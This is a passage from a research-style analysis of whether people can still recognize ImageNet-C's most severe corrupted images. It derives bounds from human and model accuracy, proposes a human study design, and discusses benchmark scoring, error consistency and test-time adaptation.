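| Pixelation | Under 10% | Clean pictures 32 pixels wide | Moderate |
| Defocus blur | 5–25% | Accuracy curves for several kinds of blur | Moderate |

### Human tests and researchers' judgments

The large human studies from Tübingen and Toronto used their own images instead of the official ImageNet-C files, so neither directly measured the share of top-severity images that people can't recognize. The Toronto study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, comes closest. Its totals work out to about 1,000 corrupted images per corruption type, with five answers for each image. A researcher could select the images with corruption strengths close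 to level 5 and count how many most viewers got wrong. But the strengths were random, so there may be only about 50 such images per type. If 20% of those were unrecognizable, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points.

The Tübingen group also has suitable data for noise, blur and contrast. In its earlier tests, different observers saw different photographs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) repeated twelve of these tests and showed the same images to several people, in order to compare human and model mistakes image by image. The same data could be used to find the images that nobody recognizes.

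Most published statements about level 5 are judgments by eye. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because the degradation "often obscures the target object, rendering classification impractical". It illustrates this with examples of fog, frost and Gaussian noise and a chart of one model's accuracy, but reports no human test. It drops level 5 for all 19 corruption types, although brightness and Gaussian noise are very unlikely to hide objects equally often. Zhang and colleagues describe level 5 images as "visibly destroyed", also without a human test.

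Average human accuracy gives only a loose limit on the share of unrecognizable images. If most viewers misname a picture, fewer than half of its answers are correct, so it uses up more than half a picture's worth of errors. This gives:

share of pictures that most viewers misname < 2 × (1 − average accuracy)

If average accuracy is 94%, the pictures that most viewers misname make up less than 12% of the set. If it is 66%, the limit is 68%. The true share is probably well below the limit in most cases, because some errors fall on pictures that most people get right.

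### Fog

Loss of contrast alone shouldn't make most objects unrecognizable in level 5 fog. If a picture contains pure white, the fog reduces its contrast to 25% of the original. In the noise test in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, people correctly named 80.5% of greyscale pictures shown at a similar contrast, 30%, without noise. Some of their errors came from the brief viewing time and from photographs that were already hard to recognize.

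People scored above 90% at full contrast in a separate test, but the difference of more than 10 points can't be attributed to fading alone, because the full-contrast score came from three people who had seen the same photographs about six months earlier.

The effect of the cloud itself is harder to assess. In Jang and colleagues' experiment with cloudy noise, people reached 50% accuracy when the photograph made up 31.5% of the mixture. A level 5 fog image is about 25% photograph and 75% cloud, so by this comparison people would recognize fewer than half of the images.

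That is probably too pessimistic. How well a cloud hides an object depends on the cloud's contrast and the size of its bumps. In the ImageNet-C code at level 5, the bumps weaken by a factor of at least 1.4 each time their spacing halves. Bumps 8 pixels apart are therefore at least five times weaker than the largest ones, so edges and small parts of the object stay fairly clear. Fog also keeps some of the picture's colour. Still, no human experiment described here used this kind of fog, so the estimate has to stay wide.

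Contrast reduction at level 5 leaves only 5% of the original contrast and is probably worse than fog for many pictures.

### Gaussian noise

The Tübingen noise data suggest that level 5 noise makes people miss between a tenth and a fifth of the pictures they would otherwise recognize at a glance. ImageNet-C's level 5 noise has a standard deviation of 0.38 on full-contrast pictures. The equivalent for pictures at 30% contrast is 0.38 × 0.3, or 0.114, which corresponds to uniform noise with a width of about 0.20. On the curve fitted earlier, people are right 66% of the time at that width, compared with 80% without noise. After correcting for guessing, this means they miss 19% of the pictures they could recognize without noise.

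This calculation treats the noise as grey, but ImageNet-C's noise is coloured and partly cancels out in brightness, where its standard deviation is about 0.75 times as large. Correcting for this gives an equivalent width of 0.15, an accuracy of 72%, and a loss of 11%.

At level 5, clipping values beyond black and white reduces the picture's contrast on a mid-grey surface by about 19% and the noise by about 17%, so the ratio between them hardly changes. The effect is larger on very bright or very dark surfaces.

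These losses are shares of answers rather than shares of pictures, but the two are probably similar for noise. Jang and colleagues found that people largely agree on which photographs are hardest to recognize in noise, so most of the lost answers should be for the same pictures.

In Dodge and Karam's preliminary trials, people still identified dog breeds well at slightly stronger noise, but they don't report the size of their pictures. If the pictures were larger than 224 pixels, the same noise would have been easier to see through.

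In the Toronto curves, human accuracy under noise falls quickly above a visual change of 0.8, and ImageNet-C's noise images seem to extend to about 0.94. Some level 5 noise images are therefore probably in the range where people were failing, though people would do better with unlimited viewing time.

### Pixelation

The evidence that people can recognize level 5 images is strongest for pixelation. A level 5 pixelated image still has 56 × 56 blocks, about three times as many as the pixels in a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. CIFAR-10 comes from Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs assembled by Antonio Torralba and colleagues. Dodge and Karam cite Torralba and colleagues for the finding that people can accurately recognize low-resolution images.

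Two sets of human answers show how well people do with CIFAR-10's pictures:

| Human answers | Accuracy on clean pictures | Limit on pictures that most viewers misname |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Ho-Phuoc's experiment | 93.9% | 12% |
| Annotators who labeled the training images | 81.9–82.8% | 34–36% |

The annotators' figures come from *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023). Both groups labeled the same kind of picture with the same ten categories, so the gap of 11 to 12 points probably reflects care and instructions more than what people can see. Classifiers trained on the annotators' imperfect labels scored 84.5% to 89.9% on new pictures, so the annotators were missing information that the pictures contained. The results from Ho-Phuoc's students are the better guide to recognizability, and all six viewers were wrong on only 0.3% of the pictures.

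The comparison slightly overstates how recognizable ImageNet-C images are, because a CIFAR-10 object usually fills most of the picture, while an ImageNet object may be a small part of the scene. A dog half as wide as the photograph is 28 blocks across at level 5, close to the width of a whole CIFAR-10 picture. A bird an eighth as wide as the photograph is only 7 blocks across, and people may well fail to name it. The block edges can also make objects harder to recognize unless viewers move back from the screen.

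With 16 everyday categories and normal-sized objects, fewer than 10% of the images should become unrecognizable. The share would be much higher if the task were telling dog breeds apart.

### Defocus blur

Level 5 defocus blur removes far more detail than level 5 pixelation. Each pixelation block averages 16 pixels, while the blurring disc averages 317. One way to compare them is to count the finest stripes that survive, in pairs of one light and one dark stripe across the picture:

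| Picture | Finest surviving pattern |
|---|---|
| Level 5 pixelation | 28 pairs |
| Clean CIFAR-10 picture | 16 pairs |
| Level 5 defocus blur | About 13 pairs |

The figure for blur uses a standard result from optics that blurring with a disc erases stripes when the disc is 1.22 times as wide as each pair of light and dark stripes. By this measure, the blurred photograph has about as much detail as a picture 26 pixels wide. Blur also fades coarser stripes, so the real loss is somewhat greater. People do well with CIFAR-10's pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, so they should still recognize most large objects in the blurred photographs, but they may miss small ones.

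The Toronto data support the same conclusion. Under glass blur, which has the same fitted human accuracy curve as defocus blur, people averaged about 82% over the whole scale of visual change. ImageNet-C has no defocus images above 0.8 on that scale. If people were right on 90% of clean pictures, the part of the scale below 0.8 can contribute at most 0.8 × 90, or 72 points, to the average, because accuracy never rises along the fitted curve. The last fifth of the scale must supply at least 10 points, so accuracy there must average at least 50%, and accuracy at 0.8 must be at least that high.

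The share of unrecognizable images is probably much higher, because the curve still has to fall towards chance level before it reaches 1. But the calculation is sensitive to how accurate people are on clean pictures. If they were right on 95% of them, the minimum at 0.8 would be only 30%.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* offers a more direct check because its public data include human accuracy at a blur close to level 5. Participants saw the images only briefly, so their accuracy could be well below what people achieve with more time.

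None of this applies directly to motion blur or zoom blur.

### The limit from model accuracy

A model's accuracy can show that labels have survived, even without human observers. If an image contains no information about its label, a model can name it correctly only by luck. When all the labels are equally common, this gives:

share of images without label information ≤ (1 − model accuracy) / (1 − guess rate)

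If a model classifies 80% of the level 5 images correctly, at most about 20% can have lost all information about their labels. Guessing barely changes this bound, because with 1,000 classes a random guess is right only 0.1% of the time.

This upper limit depends on the model's accuracy. One of Zhang and colleagues' classifiers is right on 36% of level 5 fog images, so at most 64% have lost their labels completely. For Gaussian noise, their three classifiers score 5%, 8% and 9%, so up to 91% could have lost their labels. Li and colleagues' average of about 60% on 16 everyday categories gives a tighter limit of 43%, but that average combines all the corruption types and many models. The best current model for each type would give a tighter limit.

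Researchers can tighten the limit further by combining several models and counting every image that at least one of them classifies correctly. With ten models and 1,000 classes, correct guesses by chance add at most about one percentage point.

A model's low accuracy doesn't show that the images are unrecognizable. By the calculation above, people seeing level 5 noise for a fifth of a second would correctly classify roughly 70% of pictures from 16 categories. That task is easier than choosing from 1,000 classes, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap between human and model accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also show a photograph of a cockatoo under level 3 salt-and-pepper noise. The bird is plainly visible, but the model classifies it as an American egret.

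High accuracy doesn't show that people can recognize the images either, since networks trained on a corruption can outperform people on it. If a model names 80% of the images correctly, at most about 20% have lost all the information needed to identify them, but people might still fail on half of all the images.

A model can also use the surroundings to identify an object. *SwordBench* describes CounterAnimal, a collection of images showing the same kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP models do much worse on the unusual backgrounds, so they partly rely on the scene. A model could name a polar bear correctly in heavy fog because the ground is white.

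A simple check is to cover the object in each clean image with a plain box and run the model again. If the model classifies 80% of the level 5 images correctly, and 25% of the clean images with the object covered, then up to 25 of the 80 points could come from the surroundings, and the model probably used the object in at least 55% of images. The box has to be rectangular because one cut to the object's outline would reveal its shape.

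### A study that would measure the share

A direct test would be surprisingly cheap. The number of photographs needed for each corruption type is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the true share of unrecognizable images. If p is 20% and the margin of error is ±5 percentage points, n is 246 photographs per corruption type. With 15 types and five viewers per photograph, the study needs 18,450 answers. If p were 50%, the same margin would require 385 photographs per type.

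An image could count as recognizable if at least three of its five viewers choose the right everyday name. With 16 options, three or more people who are purely guessing will all hit the right answer only about 0.2% of the time. The rule is less strict when people see part of the answer:

| Each viewer's chance of being right | Chance that at least three of five are right |
|---|---|
| 6.25% (pure guessing among 16) | 0.2% |
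| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

A viewer who can tell only that the picture shows a four-legged animal has a 25% chance of guessing the right answer, and about a tenth of such images would count as recognizable through guessing. To identify these images, the researchers could ask after each answer whether the person saw the object or guessed. Dodge and Karam offered no "don't know" option because they wanted people to make their best guess. With a follow-up question, people would still make that guess, and their doubt would be recorded too.

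The study should also test people on the clean versions of the same photographs, so that bad labels and tiny objects don't count as damage from the corruption. Suppose 16 of the 246 photographs fail the three-of-five rule even when clean, and these 16 and another 46 fail under level 5 fog. Without the clean versions, the estimated unrecognizable share would be 62/246, or 25%. Excluding the 16 photographs that fail when clean gives 46/230, or 20%.

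If all the corruption types use the same photographs, they need only one set of clean answers. With 246 photographs, that set adds only 1,230 answers. Sharing photographs also makes comparisons between fog and noise more precise, because differences between the photographs affect both types.

Rounding up to 256 photographs makes the plan work out evenly:

1. Choose 16 photographs at random from each of the 16 everyday categories.
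2. Take the official level 5 file of each photograph for all 15 corruption types, and add the clean version cropped in the same way. This gives 16 conditions.
3. Show each of 80 people all 256 photographs in random order, each in one condition only. Every person sees one photograph from each category in each condition.
4. Give people unlimited time, and collect five answers for every photograph in every condition.

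This comes to 20,480 answers. At six seconds each, they would take 34 hours in total, or about 26 minutes per person. Extra time on difficult pictures might double that, which is still small compared with the Toronto experiment.

Each person also sees 16 clean photographs, to identify people who aren't trying. An attentive person should get about 15 right, while someone clicking at random would get about one. Each image gets only five answers, so one careless person could change the result for many images, and the researchers should replace anyone who scores below a limit set in advance. They should also screen for normal vision and colour blindness, as Li and colleagues did, and include a few practice rounds with other photographs.

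People can also use the surroundings to identify an object. To check for this, five additional people could classify all 256 clean photographs with a box covering the object. If most of them still choose "airplane" because they see a runway, a correct answer on the heavily noisy version of that photograph is weak evidence that the airplane itself is visible.

The result would apply to a set of images drawn equally from these 16 categories. These categories are unusually clear, so the share of unrecognizable images is probably higher in the full dataset. A second study could draw photographs from all 1,000 classes and ask people to type what they see.

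A smaller study could begin with fog, contrast reduction and glass blur. Fog has the widest range of plausible answers, level 5 contrast reduction leaves very little of the picture, and ResNet-50 does much worse on glass blur than on defocus blur. Pixelation is less urgent. Testing these three corruption types and the clean photographs would take only 20 people if each person still judged all 256 photographs.

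## Scoring models below and beyond the human threshold

A researcher who finds that people can't recognize some of a benchmark's level 5 images can address this in the scoring without changing the images. The main options are to keep all five levels, drop level 5, weight images by how well people recognize them, or report separate scores for the images people can and can't recognize.

The choice can change which model comes first. In this invented example, two models have the following accuracies (in percent) on one corruption type:

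| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average of all five | Average of first four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 75 | 68 | 50 | 20 | 58.6 | 68.3 |
| Model B | 76 | 71 | 65 | 52 | 35 | 59.8 | 66.0 |

B scores higher than A on average across all five levels, but lower across the first four. A is 3 or 4 points better at levels 1 to 3, so B's overall lead comes from its 15-point advantage at level 5.

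### Dropping levels

Dropping level 5 is simple, but it discards level 5 images that people can still recognize. It makes more sense to drop levels separately for each corruption type. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* does this in its benchmark scores by excluding any condition in which average human accuracy is below 20%. For example, it drops contrast of 3% and 1%, and blur with a standard deviation of 15 or 40 pixels.

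That cut-off is too lenient for judging whether a corruption preserves an image's label. With 16 categories, people who score 20% recognize only about 15% of the images after correction for guessing. The Tübingen group chose the cut-off for a different purpose, which was to compare models' mistakes with people's, and that comparison is pointless when people are guessing.

The list of dropped conditions also provides some evidence about ImageNet-C. The 5% contrast and 5-pixel blur conditions were both kept, and they are close to level 5 contrast reduction and level 5 defocus blur. People therefore correctly identified at least 20% of such images after seeing them for a fifth of a second.

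### Weighting levels or splitting the score

Weighting each level by the share of its images that people recognize keeps level 5 but reduces its influence. If those shares are 95%, 90%, 85%, 70% and 30%, model A scores 65.5% and model B scores 64.4%. B would lead if people recognized more than 57% of the level 5 images. By the estimates in the previous section, people with unlimited time probably recognize at least 60% of level 5 images under fog, and more under Gaussian noise, pixelation and defocus blur. For those four corruption types, B would probably stay ahead, and dropping level 5 would wrongly rank A first.

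Weighting by level still doesn't show which images a model gets right. Suppose there are 100 images per level, and people can recognize all of them except 40 at level 5. A gets 19 of the readable level 5 images right and one of the unreadable ones. B's 35 correct answers could be split in different ways:

| | Readable images, all levels | Unreadable images |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 63.5% | 2.5% |
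| Model B, with 33 readable and 2 unreadable correct | 64.6% | 5% |
| Model B, with 21 readable and 14 unreadable correct | 62.0% | 35% |

In the second row, B is more accurate than A on images that people can recognize. In the third, B is less accurate than A on those images, and its overall lead comes from images that people can't recognize. B's accuracy at each severity level is the same in both rows, so we can distinguish the two cases only by splitting the results image by image, according to whether people can recognize each one.

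Reporting two scores is the most informative option, but it requires several human answers per image. One group of viewers should sort the images and a different group should provide the human score. Some images pass the sorting test through lucky guesses, so the first group's accuracy on the selected images would be too high. Researchers without human data can at least publish the accuracy at every severity level, so readers can apply their own cut-off later.

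### Whether accuracy beyond people should count

One view is that a system only needs to succeed where people do, as Hu and colleagues suggest in their title, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. This view suits a system that takes over a task from people, such as spotting pedestrians, because human performance is already the standard for that task. Rewarding success on images people can't recognize can also hide failures, as with the version of model B that scores higher overall but does worse on readable images.

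The opposing view is that answering correctly from faint evidence is a useful skill. A camera that can find a car in fog too thick for the driver to see through is better than one that can't. Li and colleagues made their strongest corruptions very hard partly to leave room for future models to improve.

Scoring right and wrong answers differently on images people can't recognize makes it easier to satisfy both views. A wrong answer may only mean that the corruption destroyed the information. But if a model is right more often than chance, some information must have survived, and the label can still be checked against the original photograph. It is therefore best to treat accuracy beyond the human threshold as a bonus, measured from the guess rate, and keep it out of the main score. HMRI and MRSI separate performance below and beyond the threshold in a similar way.

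A correct answer doesn't show that the model recognized the object, because it may have relied on the background. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes classifiers that find strong evidence for a class in regions with no meaningful features. The same doubt applies to images that people can recognize, since a model may label an image "dog" because of the lawn.

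A researcher can check this with the box test from the previous section, adding the corruption after covering the object. If B's accuracy on the unreadable images fell only from 35% to 30%, B would mostly be recognizing scenes. That may be fine for sorting holiday photographs, but it is much less useful in a car that has to notice a deer on a motorway, where deer rarely appear.

### The shrinking human lead

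Accuracy above human level was mostly a theoretical issue until models began to reach it. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* documented this change in 2021 with 85,120 trials from 90 people. Its 17 datasets were the 12 earlier Tübingen distortions and five image sets from other studies: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylized pictures, and pictures combining one object's shape with another's texture.

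The study compared people with 52 models. Averaged over the 17 datasets, AlexNet scored 43.4%, ResNet-50 55.9% and CLIP 70.8%. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, reached 82.9%. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the human average on this benchmark as 72%. The best models were ahead of people on 12 datasets, but people were still more robust on sketches, edges, silhouettes, shape-texture conflicts and blur. Larger training sets explained more of the improvement than new architectures did. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, so the study shows only that models had overtaken people at recognizing briefly seen pictures.

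Many models have since overtaken people on silhouettes too. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reported an average silhouette accuracy of 75% for people and 54% for standard networks. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with the human answers from the same experiment, including multimodal models that take images and answer in text. Of the 45, 34 were more accurate than people.

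The multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also outscored the average observer on LAION-C, with 54.1% and 50.2% compared with 47.0%. GPT-4o was still behind the average observer on the Mosaic and Glitched corruptions. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now. None of these comparisons used the official ImageNet-C files, but together they make it unlikely that people still have a general advantage in recognizing corrupted pictures seen briefly.

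### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different images. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced for comparing people with networks, measures how far their mistakes coincide beyond chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

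Here, two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. The result is 1 if they fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their mistakes overlap only as much as expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 images right, and 12 of the images they get wrong are the same. Both are then right on 72 images and wrong on 12, so they agree on 84%. If their mistakes were independent, the expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32, which is 0.5. If they had shared only four mistakes, error consistency would be 0.

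When a model and a person are equally accurate, an error consistency of 0.5 would result if the model copied the person's success or failure on half of the images and was right or wrong independently on the rest (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*).

Error consistency is harder to interpret when the model and the person differ in accuracy. If the model gets 95 of 100 images right and the person gets 80, error consistency can't exceed 0.35, even if all five of the model's mistakes are among the person's 20. A perfect model always scores 0 because it makes no mistakes to share. Low consistency in a very accurate model is therefore partly due to its accuracy and doesn't prove that it processes images differently from people.

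Wolff and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.43 between people on the Tübingen benchmark. A large CLIP-type model had a consistency with people of only 0.28 and an accuracy of 78%. Slightly blurring the model's test images raised its consistency to 0.37 and lowered its accuracy to 72%, the same as people's. Wolff and colleagues conclude that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people don't.

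However, some of the model's extra accuracy may come from detail that people could also use if they had longer to look. Wolff and colleagues explain the blur by noting that people who see a picture for only 200 milliseconds are less sensitive to fine detail, much as if the picture were blurred. They did not test longer viewing, partly because people would then make too few mistakes to compare.

The silhouette results show a similar gap between accuracy and consistency. Of the 34 models that beat people, only four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the consistency between people. The test had only 80 silhouettes, so the exact number of models that reach the human level is uncertain. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 images, a 95% confidence interval can span about 0.2, roughly the size of the human-machine gap found in 2021. They reanalysed the 2021 data and confirmed the gap,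 but found that many differences between models are not statistically significant.

One recommendation is to compare models on images that people recognize correctly half of the time, because differences in the models' accuracy then don't distort the score. For ImageNet-C, this means choosing corruption severities near the 50% recognition threshold. Far beyond that threshold, people's mistakes become mostly random, so there is little pattern in them for a model to match.

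The choice of levels affects this ranking too. Xu and colleagues found that convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers under moderate difficulty, but the order reversed under severe difficulty, which an average over all levels would hide.

### Test-time adaptation at level 5

Many papers on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model while it is in use, report ImageNet-C results only for level 5, as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* does. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) reports level 5 "following prior work", and *Tempora* (2026) compares nine methods at level 5. *IMSE* (2026) uses level 5 for its main comparison, but also tests a sequence in which each corruption rises from level 1 to level 5 and back down. These four papers can't establish how common the practice is, but they show that it is current and that researchers adopt it from earlier work.

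Level 5 is attractive for testing adaptation methods because they have the most to correct there. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) covers all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. TENT, a method that adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident, raised average accuracy from 86.90% to 90.87% at level 1 and from 56.49% to 81.42% at level 5. Reporting only level 5 would show the gain of about 25 points but omit the much smaller gain of about 4 points under mild corruption.

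The high accuracy after adaptation also shows that most of those level 5 images keep some information about their labels. The formula in the previous section implies that at most about 21% can have lost all of it. This limit applies only to CIFAR-10-C, whose settings differ from ImageNet-C's, and doesn't show how many of the images people can recognize.

If some images at ImageNet-C's level 5 are unreadable to people, comparisons between methods are still fair in that every method is tested on the same images, but the size of a gain becomes ambiguous. Suppose 20% of the images are unreadable, and two methods each raise overall accuracy from 40% to 50%. If the first method's gain is entirely on readable images, its accuracy on those images rises by 12.5 points. If six of the second method's ten points come from unreadable images, its accuracy on readable images rises by only 5 points.

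Unreadable images could also affect adaptation. When TENT makes a model's prediction more confident on an image with nothing recognizable in it, it may be reinforcing a guess, and that change carries over to later images. Researchers could measure this by running a method with and without the unreadable images and comparing its accuracy on the readable ones.

This problem affects *WISE-ATTA* most directly, because it studies when to request the correct label for an image a model has received. On ImageNet-C, that label comes from the original photograph, however strong the corruption is. In real use, a person might have to label the corrupted image without seeing the original. If 15% of the images were unreadable and images were chosen for labeling at random, the person could not reliably label 15% of those chosen. The share would probably be higher if most of the chosen images were difficult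 ones.

Reporting level 3 as well as level 5 would take only one more run per corruption type and would show whether a method still helps on images that people are much more likely to recognize.
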